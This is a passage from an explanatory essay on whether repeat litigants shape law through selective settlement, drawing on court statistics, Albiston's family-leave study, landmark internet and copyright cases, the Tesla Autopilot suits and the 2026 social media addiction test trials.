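Plaintiffs' win rate in the federal trial courts has changed by much more than the differences in these appeals. Plaintiffs won 70% of civil cases that went to judgment in 1985, but in recent decades their win rate has hovered at or below 40%, according to figures from Alexandra Lahav and Peter Siegelman reported in Engstrom and Engstrom's *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*.

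Selection alone could produce a fall of this size. Suppose 100 cases go to judgment and plaintiffs win 70 of them. If defendants had settled 50 of those 70 first, plaintiffs would have won 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%. The win rate would have fallen by 30 points with the same law, judges and claims, and 50 more plaintiffs would have received a settlement. Conversely, if courts became hostile to plaintiffs and plaintiffs dropped their weaker claims, the win rate could drift back up, as Priest and Klein predicted, while fewer people received any money.

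The Engstroms offer several other explanations. Federal courts may hear more of the cases that plaintiffs usually lose, such as prisoners' suits. Judges have changed, and years of stories about frivolous lawsuits have made jurors more sceptical. Courts also decide more cases before trial, which tends to help defendants. In 1975 trials outnumbered summary judgments by more than two to one, but summary judgments may now outnumber trials by about six to one.

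The law has become less favourable to plaintiffs as well. The Supreme Court has restricted expert testimony, limited class actions and sent more claims to arbitration. Congress has made it harder for investors and prisoners to sue, and state legislatures have capped damages. These changes may explain part of the fall. Since legislatures wrote many of the new rules, the fall is weak evidence of whether companies obtained them by choosing which cases to fight. Lempert suspects that wealthy interests have gained more from influencing legislation than from trying to shape precedent, and that they get far more for each dollar they spend on lobbyists than on litigators.

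A recorded win may also be worth very little. Businesses win most of the debt cases they bring in small claims courts, but they often collect only a fraction of the money. Lempert cites a 1984 study by Neil Vidmar, who counted a business as the winner only if the court awarded it at least half of what it had asked for. By that measure, businesses did no better than individuals. A defendant can also lose and still get what it wanted, because, as Epp notes, some parties litigate for delay or publicity.

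Settlement amounts would be a better measure of who comes out ahead, but they are usually secret. The Engstroms describe one setting with some evidence. Most large American property and casualty insurers have used Colossus, a program that values injury claims from road accidents. A claims handler enters the injuries, the treatment and the name of the claimant's lawyer. The program compares the claim with a large database and recommends a settlement range. Insurers reportedly settle these claims for about 20% less than they did before.

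Critics say some insurers got low figures by leaving large settlements and verdicts out of the data. Allstate agreed to a $10 million settlement with regulators and changed how it used the program, although the investigation found no systemic underpayment. If the 20% figure is right, the insurers gained a good deal from handling many similar claims, and a study of court judgments would miss all of that gain.

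### Losing by winning

Albiston's *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (1999) provides the best-known evidence that legal rules move in favour of repeat players. She studied judicial opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, which gives eligible American employees up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave for reasons such as a new baby or a serious illness, and generally protects their jobs while they are away. Because the Act was new, judges had to work out what it meant in the first cases.

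Suppose a warehouse fires an employee for taking leave to care for his sick mother. If the Act clearly covers him, the warehouse may give him his job back after a letter from his lawyer, and the dispute never reaches court. If he sues and has good evidence, the warehouse can settle. If his evidence is weaker, it can ask for summary judgment.

The judge's ruling on the motion affects the law differently depending on who wins. If the employer wins, the case ends, usually with an opinion explaining why the Act did not protect this employee. The employee can then appeal, which may produce binding precedent. If the employer loses, the case continues, and the judge has less need to write a long opinion. The employer can settle before a trial or an appeal.

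Suppose 100 employees complain and their employers pay 70 of them early. The employers seek summary judgment against the other 30, win 20 of those motions and settle the 10 cases where the motion is denied. Eighty employees have received something, but a lawyer who looks up the Act will find 20 decisions explaining why an employee lost and at most 10, probably shorter, explaining why a claim could proceed. All the appeals will come from the 20 employees who lost.

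Albiston calls this the paradox of losing by winning. Employees who get their leave or a payment have used the law successfully, but Albiston writes that their success "removes their experiences from the judicial determination of rights". The judges who interpret the Act therefore see mainly employees it failed to help. She also argues that early opinions can influence later ones, so the effect may last after the Act stops being new. In her view, courts end up resolving disputes for one group of people and making law from the cases of another, which raises doubts about the law's legitimacy.

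Albiston's study makes it plausible that a defendant can lose most disputes and still end up with favourable precedents. It is much weaker evidence that employers planned this. Lempert, who admired the study, notes that its data don't show whether the employers who won had faced other claims under the Act, or whether employers chose their motions strategically or filed them in every case. If the motions were routine, they could still skew the law, but the advantage would belong to defendants in general, and a small firm sued for the first time would contribute to the skew as much as a national chain.

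Lempert also suggests that the employers' victories may have come from judges appointed by Presidents Reagan and Bush. More liberal appeals courts might have reversed many of those rulings, and the employers' strategy would then have produced precedents for employees. He also asks whether claims that succeeded when the Act was new later began to fail. If they didn't, the opinions may only have shown limits that lawyers had recognised from the start. Without that comparison, it is hard to say that the law changed.

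Money could also explain the employers' success. Grossman and colleagues quote a 1995 opinion in which Judge Richard Posner cited Galanter while ruling against an employee who alleged discrimination. Posner wrote that an hourly worker can rarely expect to win enough to pay for gathering strong evidence, while employers have reason to spend heavily on these cases to deter other suits. He was not confident that the employer was innocent of discrimination, but the employee hadn't presented enough evidence, perhaps because he couldn't afford to. In such a case, the employer gets a favourable published opinion without having picked a weak claim to fight.

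There is better evidence that some companies can now choose their cases deliberately. The Engstroms describe tools that Walmart developed with the law firm Ogletree Deakins and the technology company LegalMation for disputes with employees and with customers who slip and fall. The tools reportedly predict the outcome of a case and the cost of fighting it, partly from who the plaintiff's lawyer is. A company with such a prediction can settle quickly with a strong claimant who has a good lawyer and go to judgment against a weaker one. The Engstroms call the result the "litigation of losers". But they rely heavily on statements by the companies involved and don't measure any change in precedent. An AI company could presumably build similar tools, although their predictions would be poor until courts had decided more AI cases.

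### Does repeat play itself matter?

Lempert objects more broadly that researchers have never shown how much repeat play contributes to the success of wealthy and powerful litigants. A large company is usually rich, experienced and often in court, so comparing it with an individual can't show which of these helped it. Experience alone is not enough, since criminal defendants with previous convictions receive harsher sentences and prosecutors can use their records to undermine their testimony. Galanter knew that some repeat players keep losing, but Lempert thinks he paid too little attention to wealth and power.

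Win rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how many claims have merit. If businesses win 90% of their debt cases but 95% of their claims are valid, they win far more often than debtors do but less often than they should. Wheeler and colleagues saw a related difficulty in that large organisations may be better at following the letter of the law and keeping good records. A company that has learned from previous lawsuits may win because it now behaves lawfully, which doesn't distort the legal system.

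Songer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of repeat play from that of wealth. They argued that money should help a party equally whether it brings an appeal or defends one, but that only the party that lost at trial can choose whether to appeal. In their data, repeat-player status mattered more for parties bringing appeals than for those defending them. Lempert thought this result was consistent with a real repeat-player advantage but didn't prove one, because government lawyers may choose their appeals more carefully for reasons unrelated to precedent.

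Lawyers probably explain part of the advantage. In *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Szmer, Songer and colleagues combined statistics with interviews of more than 60 federal appeals judges. They found that repeat players hire better lawyers, who contribute independently to their success. Yoav Dotan's study of the Israeli High Court, which Lempert discusses, compared stronger and weaker parties suing public agencies. The differences were small and disappeared when the weaker parties had lawyers. This supports Galanter's view that a specialist lawyer can offset much of a one-shotter's disadvantage. But Lempert warns that a repeat-player lawyer may have reason to accept a settlement that is bad for the client.

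A better study would compare litigants who differ only in whether they are repeat players. Suppose two companies of similar size, with equally good lawyers, face similar claims that their chatbots injured users. The first expects hundreds more claims, while the second has stopped offering chatbots and expects none. If the first company paid more than the second to settle strong claims and fought weak ones harder, this would be good evidence that it was playing for rules. Researchers would have to count how often each company faced this kind of claim, because earlier studies often treated every business as a repeat player, even if it had never faced a similar case.

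The researchers would also need the confidential settlements, including payments to people who never sued. Experts could rate the strength of each claim without knowing how it ended. To test whether the law had changed, researchers could follow claims with similar facts over several years and see whether the kinds that once succeeded began to fail before judges with similar politics.

Even this design might miss variation in the effect. Lempert suggests that experience could matter most when neither side can afford top lawyers. A strong one-shotter can hire them, so a strong repeat player's only remaining advantage would be the ability to litigate for favorable precedent. Newspaper groups suing over AI training may be able to hire such lawyers, unlike most people who say a chatbot injured them.

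### Repeat players in arbitration

Researchers have also measured repeat play in arbitration, where they can sometimes see how often the same employers and arbitrators return. In a 1997 study of employment disputes, Lisa Bingham found that employees did worse against employers who had arbitrated more than once in her sample. Alexander Colvin found the same pattern in a larger study in 2011, and also found that employees did worse when the arbitrator had handled an earlier case involving the same employer.

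Colvin's result about returning arbitrators is consistent with their favouring a company that may hire them again. But employers who arbitrate often also tend to be large, so Lempert's objection about wealth applies here too. These employers may also settle strong complaints before arbitration begins, leaving the weaker ones to be arbitrated.

Many complaints never reach an arbitrator. Epp discusses research by Lauren Edelman and Mark Suchman on the private dispute systems inside large organisations, where the mediators come almost entirely from management and have strong incentives to protect its interests. Lempert accepts that such a system may favour the company, but thinks it could still help a worker who otherwise has no practical way to challenge a dismissal.

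Because arbitration awards don't create precedent, these studies can show only that repeat players win more, not whether the rules move their way. But courts gave companies one of their most useful rules by letting them use standard contracts to keep disputes away from judges. Lempert says existing law didn't force courts to do this, and he wonders whether they would have agreed so readily if they had felt less overwhelmed by their caseloads.

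## How did earlier copyright and internet cases set the rules for technology companies?

Individual cases offer some evidence of how a company obtained a particular rule and whether it planned to, which court statistics can't show. According to the theory of selective settlement, a repeat player should have paid to settle with the opponents whose facts could hurt it and gone to judgment against the rest. Four disputes, over online libel, video recorders, music sharing and scanned books, produced rules that technology companies have relied on or worked around ever since.

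### Zeran v. AOL

In May 1995 a New York trial judge ruled against Prodigy, one of the largest online services of the time, over a libellous message from an unknown user. A bookshop is liable for a libel only if it knows about it, while a newspaper can be liable even if it doesn't. The judge treated Prodigy like a newspaper because it screened its bulletin boards. Prodigy settled with the plaintiff, the brokerage Stratton Oakmont, and asked the judge to cancel the ruling. He refused because there was so little other law on the subject. Congress overturned the ruling in February 1996 with Section 230, which says that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information someone else provides.

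Kenneth Zeran's case was the first to require a court to decide what those words meant. Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the bombing and listed Zeran's home phone number in Seattle. The appeals court's opinion, Wilkinson's *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), describes abusive calls every two minutes, including death threats. Zeran called AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing.

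If AOL was choosing which cases to fight by their facts, it should have settled with Zeran, but it changed lawyers instead. Patrick Carome, who argued the case for AOL, describes what happened in *A Brief History of Section 230, With Patrick Carome*, a podcast from the think tank ITIF. AOL had the case moved from Oklahoma to Virginia, where it was based, and asked several law firms how they would defend it. Its first lawyers hadn't relied on Section 230, apparently because the advertisements predated the statute. Carome's firm proposed basing the whole defence on it.

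Zeran argued that Section 230 stopped courts from treating AOL as a newspaper but not as a bookshop, so AOL was liable once he had told it about the hoax. Wilkinson, writing for a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel, replied that libel law counts a bookshop as one kind of publisher, so the statute protected AOL either way. He also thought liability after a complaint would harm free speech, because a service that could be sued for leaving a message up, but not for taking it down, would delete whatever anyone complained about.

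Techdirt's *The First Hard Case* (2020) praises the court for not letting Zeran's ordeal lead it to adopt a bad rule. The ordeal may also have made the rule more valuable to AOL. Because AOL asked for judgment before any evidence was heard, the court had to assume that Zeran's account was true. Its ruling therefore covered a company that knew about a libel and was slow to remove it, and almost any later defendant would have more favorable facts. An expected win over a weak claimant may do little for later cases. When a dispute depends only on what a statute means, a company seeking a favorable precedent may therefore gain more by fighting a sympathetic plaintiff, although it also takes a bigger risk.

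AOL's search for a new defence fits that kind of planning, but it also fits a simple wish to win. The wording of the statute mattered. In England, where the equivalent law protected only services that didn't know about a libel, the internet provider Demon lost a similar case in 1999 and later paid to settle. But the American wording didn't require such a broad ruling. A 1998 critique, FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, argued that Wilkinson went well beyond the statute and its history. Samir Jain, whom Wilkinson's opinion lists among AOL's lawyers, later wrote an essay called "The Non-Inevitable Breadth of the 'Zeran' Decision".

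Goldman (2017), in *Commemorating the 20 Year Anniversary of Zeran v. AOL*, notes that Carome himself partly credits luck for the ruling and its speed. On 4 January 1996, a month before Section 230 became law, Zeran sued a radio station that had repeated the hoax, but he didn't sue AOL until April. Wilkinson held that the statute covered lawsuits filed after it was enacted. If Zeran had sued AOL in January too, the company might not have had this defence.

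*Zeran*, a Fourth Circuit decision, binds federal trial courts in only five states. But by 2017 every federal appeals court to consider its rule had applied it, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Zeran v. AOL and Its Inconsistent Legacy* (2017). NPR's *The story of Section 230 goes back to an AOL troll* (2021) counted 350 citations by judges. AOL soon used the rule it had won in another case, *Doe v. AOL*, in which a mother sued because a man had used AOL's chat rooms to market videos of her son's sexual abuse. The lower courts followed *Zeran*, and in 2001 the Florida Supreme Court agreed by one vote.

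People who had never planned any litigation also benefited. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, the defendant was an individual who had reposted someone else's article. A lower court had sided with the plaintiffs, but the California Supreme Court reversed in 2006. The justices admitted that broad immunity had "some troubling consequences", but they called the law settled and left any change to Congress.

The core of the rule, that a service isn't liable for leaving up a user's libel after a complaint, has lasted 29 years, but the rule's limits are less settled. In *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc.* (2024), the Third Circuit held that Section 230 doesn't protect a platform's own expression, which in that case included its algorithm's recommendations. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a Ninth Circuit judge urging the full court to reconsider the circuit's broader protection for recommendations.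 Other plaintiffs have based their claims on how a product works instead of what users post, as in the recent social media trials.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit also made it harder for companies to get early appellate rulings. Meta and TikTok had appealed after trial judges refused to use Section 230 to dismiss claims against them. The court said the statute gives only "a defense to liability" (quoted in MLex, *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026), so the companies must wait until their cases end to appeal. Cope objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that small services will have to pay for long lawsuits they should have escaped. Early Section 230 appeals in the Ninth Circuit will now come mostly from plaintiffs who lost, as in family leave cases.

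### Sony v. Universal

Both sides were repeat players in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court case. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 because owners of its Betamax video recorder were copying the studios' television programmes. The studios alleged contributory infringement, or helping someone else to infringe a copyright.

The studios prepared their evidence as Galanter would have expected. They named one Betamax owner, William Griffiths, as a defendant, but he was a client of their law firm and they asked for nothing from him. He testified that he would have erased his recordings of Universal programmes if the studios' lawyers hadn't asked him to keep them.

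The two sides could have agreed on a royalty for each machine, but the deal would have bound only Sony and the two studios, not the other studios or manufacturers such as Hitachi, Sanyo and Toshiba, which all filed briefs supporting Sony. Because the precedent mattered so much to both sides, even a small disagreement about who was likely to win could have led to a trial. Sony won at trial in 1979 and lost on appeal in 1981. The Supreme Court heard arguments twice before ruling for Sony, five to four.

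In Sony v. Universal (1984), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a copying device isn't liable for its customers' infringement if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court also held that recording a free broadcast to watch later is fair use.

The evidence explains this result better than case selection does. In the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners used their recorders at least half the time to watch a programme later. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they didn't mind people recording their games at home. The studios couldn't prove that the recorders had harmed them or were likely to. The Copyright Act had no rule on the makers of copying equipment, and the majority didn't want to expand copyright without guidance from Congress. Still, four justices dissented on the same evidence.

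Playing for rules works only if a company can tell which rule will help it, and the studios misjudged which rule they needed. In 1982 the head of their trade association compared the video recorder to the Boston Strangler. But as Carrier and Slater (2025) point out in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, the recorder created a home video market that eventually brought in more than the box office.

### Napster and Grokster

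Napster was a much weaker opponent than Sony. Its users found songs through an index on Napster's servers and copied them from one another's computers. The major record companies sued in December 1999, when the service was months old. In February 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that the *Sony* rule didn't protect a service that knew of specific infringing files and failed to block them. Napster then offered the record companies $1 billion over five years to settle. They refused. They already had their precedent, and they may have doubted that Napster could pay. Napster shut down that July.

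Newer services such as Grokster avoided Napster's problem by not using a central index. A trial judge and the Ninth Circuit thought *Sony* protected them. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a company that encourages people to infringe is liable even if its product has lawful uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) cites Grokster's marketing to Napster users as an example of such encouragement. Grokster closed within months and agreed to pay $50 million.

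These cases fit the theory, but with the sides reversed. The music and film companies were the repeat players, and as plaintiffs they could also choose whom to sue. *Copyright Laws and Cases*, a set of university course notes, says that Napster had counted on the record industry not bothering to sue individual users. The industry sued the services first, then sued individuals when the copying continued.

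But the facts of the cases explain Napster's and Grokster's losses just as well. Most Betamax owners were recording programmes to watch once, while people mainly used Napster and Grokster to get copyrighted music and films for free. A well-funded company with the same product would probably have lost too. The record companies may have picked these defendants because their conduct was so blatant, in which case selection and bad facts both contributed to the losses.

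Grokster's loss was narrower than larger technology companies had reason to fear. In separate opinions, six justices split three to three on whether *Sony* would have protected Grokster if it hadn't promoted infringement. Because Grokster had promoted it, the Court could rule against the company without changing *Sony*. Other companies could avoid liability under the new rule by being careful about their advertising and what their staff wrote in emails.

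Twenty-one years later, the ruling against Grokster even helped a large defendant. A jury had ordered Cox, an internet provider, to pay music companies $1 billion for continuing to serve customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the verdict 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Seven justices limited contributory infringement to the situations in *Sony* and *Grokster*. Under their rule, a company is liable only if it encourages the infringement or provides a service tailored to it, so knowing that some customers infringe is not enough.

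Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says the Supreme Court's ruling upends decades of lower-court decisions that based liability on knowledge of infringement. *Napster* was one of those decisions, so its knowledge standard probably lasted 25 years. The Congressional Research Service expects the new rule to make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users generate. Sony's music business, the lead plaintiff, lost partly because of the rule its parent company had won in 1984.

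### Authors Guild v. Google

Google began scanning whole libraries of books in 2004 without asking the copyright owners. The Authors Guild and five large publishers sued the next year. In 2008 all sides agreed to a $125 million settlement that would also have let Google sell access to out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected. Because the authors had sued as a class, the settlement needed a judge's approval. Judge Denny Chin rejected it in 2011, partly because it would have given Google an advantage over competitors who hadn't copied books without permission.

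The publishers settled separately in 2012, but the Authors Guild continued its lawsuit. Chin ruled in 2013 that Google's book scanning was fair use, and the Second Circuit agreed in 2015. The appeals court considered Google's purpose, letting people search inside books, very different from the purpose of the books themselves. It also found that the short extracts in the search results didn't replace the originals. Google had limited the extracts by permanently blocking parts of every page, and even after long efforts the authors' researchers could recover only about 16% of a book.

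The Google Books case is the worst fit for selective settlement. Google tried to pay its opponents to settle, which would have given up the chance of a precedent, and it got one of the most useful rulings in technology law because a judge rejected the deal. Google would presumably have preferred the deal, which included sales rights that no rival had. The fair use ruling helps anyone who wants to scan books, although Carrier and Slater note that few companies could afford to match Google's 40 million scans. Google's separate deal with the publishers looks a little more like selection, but the Authors Guild had its own interest in precedent and was not an easy opponent.

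Google's careful design and the legal climate of the time are better explanations. In *Anthropic Settlement Has Historic Implications* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), the law professor Jonathan Barnett says that courts read fair use broadly for about two decades, when many academics and technologists doubted that the internet needed copyright at all. He thinks the Supreme Court began to reverse this in 2023 with a decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation. In 2024 the Second Circuit itself rejected a fair use defence from the Internet Archive, whose free digital lending competed with book sales. The *Google Books* ruling still stands, but after less than a decade it was easier to distinguish than *Zeran* had been at the same age.

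### Early rulings and weak defendants

An early appellate ruling can set the rules in a field for decades, as *Zeran* did. In the Daily Journal's *The law that built the internet and continues to test the courts* (2026), Goldman says it "cleared the field" because it came before there were many contrary precedents. He also thinks judges are bolder when they interpret a statute than when they interpret the Constitution, because Congress can correct them. The Supreme Court left the rule in place when it declined to hear Zeran's appeal. In *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp.* (2026), it declined to hear another Section 230 case, despite a brief from Florida and sixteen other states.

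Many early rulings don't last, and people tend to forget them. The Prodigy decision lasted nine months. The Ninth Circuit's ruling against Sony lasted just over two years and its ruling for Grokster less than one, because the Supreme Court took both cases. A ruling's influence also depends on the kind of question it answers. In *Zeran*, Judge Wilkinson gave Section 230 a general meaning that other judges could apply in a sentence, while a fair use ruling depends on details such as how much of a book a reader can see. A first appellate decision on AI training may therefore settle less than *Zeran* did. One sign of similar influence would be other appeals courts adopting the decision without examining how the next company's model works.

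A weak defendant's case can also set the rule for stronger companies. Napster's loss exposed every later service that knew its users were infringing, including companies that could spend far more on lawyers. A large company can file a brief in a small rival's case, but it can't make the rival settle, appeal or hire a better lawyer. Settling its own cases doesn't help if another company loses on the same question. The early test of this in AI law is the *Thomson Reuters* case, in which a judge rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, a small legal search company that had shut down years earlier.

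## What happened when makers of automated cars and social media companies faced juries?

Until August 2025, no American jury had held Tesla liable for a death involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Until March 2026, none had held a social media company liable for making its app addictive. Settlements explain part of the delay in the car cases but much less of it in the social media cases, because judges had ended many earlier lawsuits by applying Section 230 as broadly as the court in *Zeran* did.

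### Uber and Tesla before 2025

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Uber settled with her husband and daughter on confidential terms within two weeks, before they had sued, so no court had to decide what a company owes to people its self-driving cars injure.

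The facts still came out when federal investigators reported in 2019 that Uber hadn't designed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber also had reasons to pay that were unrelated to precedent. Arizona's governor had just suspended its tests, and a lawsuit would have kept the death in the news.

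Tesla went to trial more often. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver is supposed to stay alert, so Tesla could ask jurors to blame the driver. Tesla won the first two Autopilot trials, both in California in 2023. In one, Justine Hsu said Autopilot had swerved her car into a kerb on a city street, where Tesla's manual warned against using it. In the other, Tesla argued that the driver, who died, had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on.

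In April 2024 Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, just before trial. Huang had probably been playing a game on his phone, but federal investigators found that Autopilot had steered his car out of its lane and towards the barrier it hit.

Tesla seems to have chosen which cases to settle and which to try based on their facts, but three cases are too few to prove a strategy. Elon Musk promised in 2022 that Tesla would never settle an unjust case against it or try to win a just one. A company that kept this promise would settle strong claims and fight weak ones even if it never considered precedent.

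### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it (Claims Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

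Tesla had a strong argument that McGee was to blame. But the victims had never chosen to use Autopilot, and their lawyers could point to how Tesla had marketed it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the opinion in which Judge Beth Bloom sent the case to a jury. She mentioned a staged 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

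On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The defence law firm WSHB calls the verdict the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. Legal costs and later claims aside, refusing made sense only if Tesla thought its chance of losing $243 million was below about 25%. After two wins it may well have thought so, and a third would have discouraged other claimants. The month after the verdict, Tesla settled with the family of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old who died in California in 2019 when a Tesla on Autopilot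 hit the vehicle he was in. This fits the theory, since a company that has just lost should expect to lose more often and so be more willing to settle.

Judge Bloom upheld the *Benavides* verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked that court to throw out the verdict and to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". One of the groups was NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google. The attorneys general of all three states also filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

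As a fallback, the attorneys general proposed limiting the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the company would owe about $170 million in total, and other carmakers would learn little about what they must build. A ruling on the duty to build safer systems would matter much more, but the claims depend on Florida law, so Florida's state courts could disagree with the ruling. Florida legislators could also change the law. According to Electrek, a bill limiting the liability of companies that make these systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

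### Suing over design instead of content

Lawyers for injured users began to get around Section 230 by suing over features the companies had built themselves. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a car going more than 100 mph. The Ninth Circuit let the case continue because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product and could win without blaming anything a user had posted.

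The youth cases extend this argument from one filter to the whole app. Suppose a 13-year-old develops an eating disorder after months on Instagram. Section 230 probably bars a claim that videos about dieting caused it, but her claim may survive if her lawyer argues that endless scrolling and late-night notifications made her use the app compulsively and ruined her sleep. The companies reply that features for organising, recommending and displaying posts can't be separated from the posts, so Section 230 should cover both.

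Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the coordinated proceeding in Los Angeles, has repeatedly rejected that reply. She also told jurors in the first trial not to consider content, according to *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026).

Leaving content out of a claim helps a plaintiff avoid Section 230 but makes it harder to prove what caused the injury. Jessica Nall, a technology litigator quoted in Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), says a plaintiff who used an app for only a few minutes a day will struggle to blame endless scrolling. That plaintiff may have to show that those minutes included harmful posts, which moves the case back towards Section 230.

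### The K.G.M. trial

By January 2026 the social media companies faced about 2,500 personal injury cases, more than 1,000 suits by school districts and about three dozen by state attorneys general. Trying them all would take decades, so judges arranged test trials, which lawyers call bellwethers. The law professor Eric Goldman explains in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) that these trials should show whether such claims are likely to succeed and what each is worth. The parties can then settle the rest.

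The first test plaintiff in Los Angeles, a young woman identified as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child. She sued Snap, TikTok, Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. Snap settled on 20 January and TikTok a week later, hours before jury selection, as Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026) reports. Goldman warned at the time that outsiders could not tell why the companies had settled. They might have wanted to avoid a particularly sympathetic victim, or just to delay.

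On 25 March, a jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded the plaintiff, K.G.M., $3 million in compensation, with 70% to come from Meta and 30% from Google. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. One juror said, "We wanted them to feel it," according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in the state's case over the company's failure to protect young users from predators.

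A loss of $6 million would be negligible for either company, but if Meta had to pay $4.2 million on each of 3,000 similar claims, the total would be $12.6 billion. Many of those claims are presumably weaker than K.G.M.'s, since her lawyers had reason to want a strong case tried first.

### Why settlements couldn't prevent a trial

Uber could keep the Tempe death out of court by paying one family. The social media companies faced thousands of plaintiffs, and whenever a test case settled, the judge would call the next one. To avoid every trial, they would have had to pay every plaintiff, and each payment would have encouraged more people to sue.

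Having four defendants made it even harder to keep the addictive-design argument from a jury. Snap and TikTok could pay to get out of the K.G.M. trial, but they couldn't stop jurors from hearing that argument against Meta and Google. The verdict also made Snap's and TikTok's remaining cases more expensive.

The companies also had less control over which claims came first. Goldman says the court and the parties used many criteria to choose test plaintiffs who would cover a range of people. The defendants did make some of the choices. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, says the defendants picked the school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, for the first federal school trial. Breathitt has about 1,600 students, while DeKalb County in Georgia has more than 90,000 and is seeking up to $4.3 billion, according to The Star's *Meta settles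 first US case over school costs* (2026). Even so, all four companies settled with Breathitt in May.

A confidential settlement is also less useful when thousands of claims share the same evidence. In a coordinated proceeding, the plaintiffs' lawyers can collect internal documents once and use them in every case, so paying one plaintiff doesn't force the next lawyer to gather the evidence again. A settlement can still keep documents from a jury and the public, which Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner and longtime critic of Snap, thinks is why the company settled again in November. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had been due to testify (Bell, 2026, *Snap settles social media addiction lawsuit to avoid trial*).

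The plaintiffs' lawyers were repeat players too. The Lanier Law Firm represented K.G.M. and the plaintiffs in the next two Los Angeles test cases, so it had reason to care how each result would affect the others. But a lawyer must relay a settlement offer to the client, who decides whether to accept it. A teenager with medical bills may reasonably take the money even if the lawyer would prefer a verdict.

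### Settlements after the verdict

The companies mostly went back to settling. No test case after K.G.M. had reached a verdict in either coordinated proceeding by early November 2026.

| Test case in 2026 | Snap | TikTok | YouTube | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., January to March | Settled | Settled | Lost at trial | Lost at trial |
| Breathitt school district, May | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |
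| R.K.C., July | Settled | Settled | Settled | Plaintiff dropped the claim |
| S.J. and K.D.B., October and November | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Four states, August | Not on trial | Not on trial | Not on trial | Settled during trial |

Meta's handling of the R.K.C. case is the clearest sign of selection by facts. Meta's lawyers said R.K.C., a Florida teenager, had opened his accounts about six months before suing. He averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. The other three companies paid him to settle, but Meta refused. Days before jury selection, he dropped his claim against Meta without payment. Goldman found this "shocking" because a small payment would have saved Meta the cost of defending a trial alone.

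But Meta didn't get a win it could cite. Nall thinks the plaintiff's side withdrew to avoid a bad verdict, as an organisation backing all the claimants would in the fifty-claims example. Each side tried to force the other's weak cases to judgment, and neither succeeded.

The last test case of the year also ended in settlements. TikTok and YouTube settled with two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., weeks before their trial. Meta settled on 30 October, after jury selection began, and Snap on 2 November, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports.

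Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks the companies are settling cases they might win. They have decent arguments about causation, but these are hard to explain to a jury that already dislikes the companies. If he is right, the companies are settling because they fear large awards, and they may have no plan to shape the law. Even so, settlements leave everyone knowing less than verdicts would about what the other claims are worth.

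### Meta's settlement with the states

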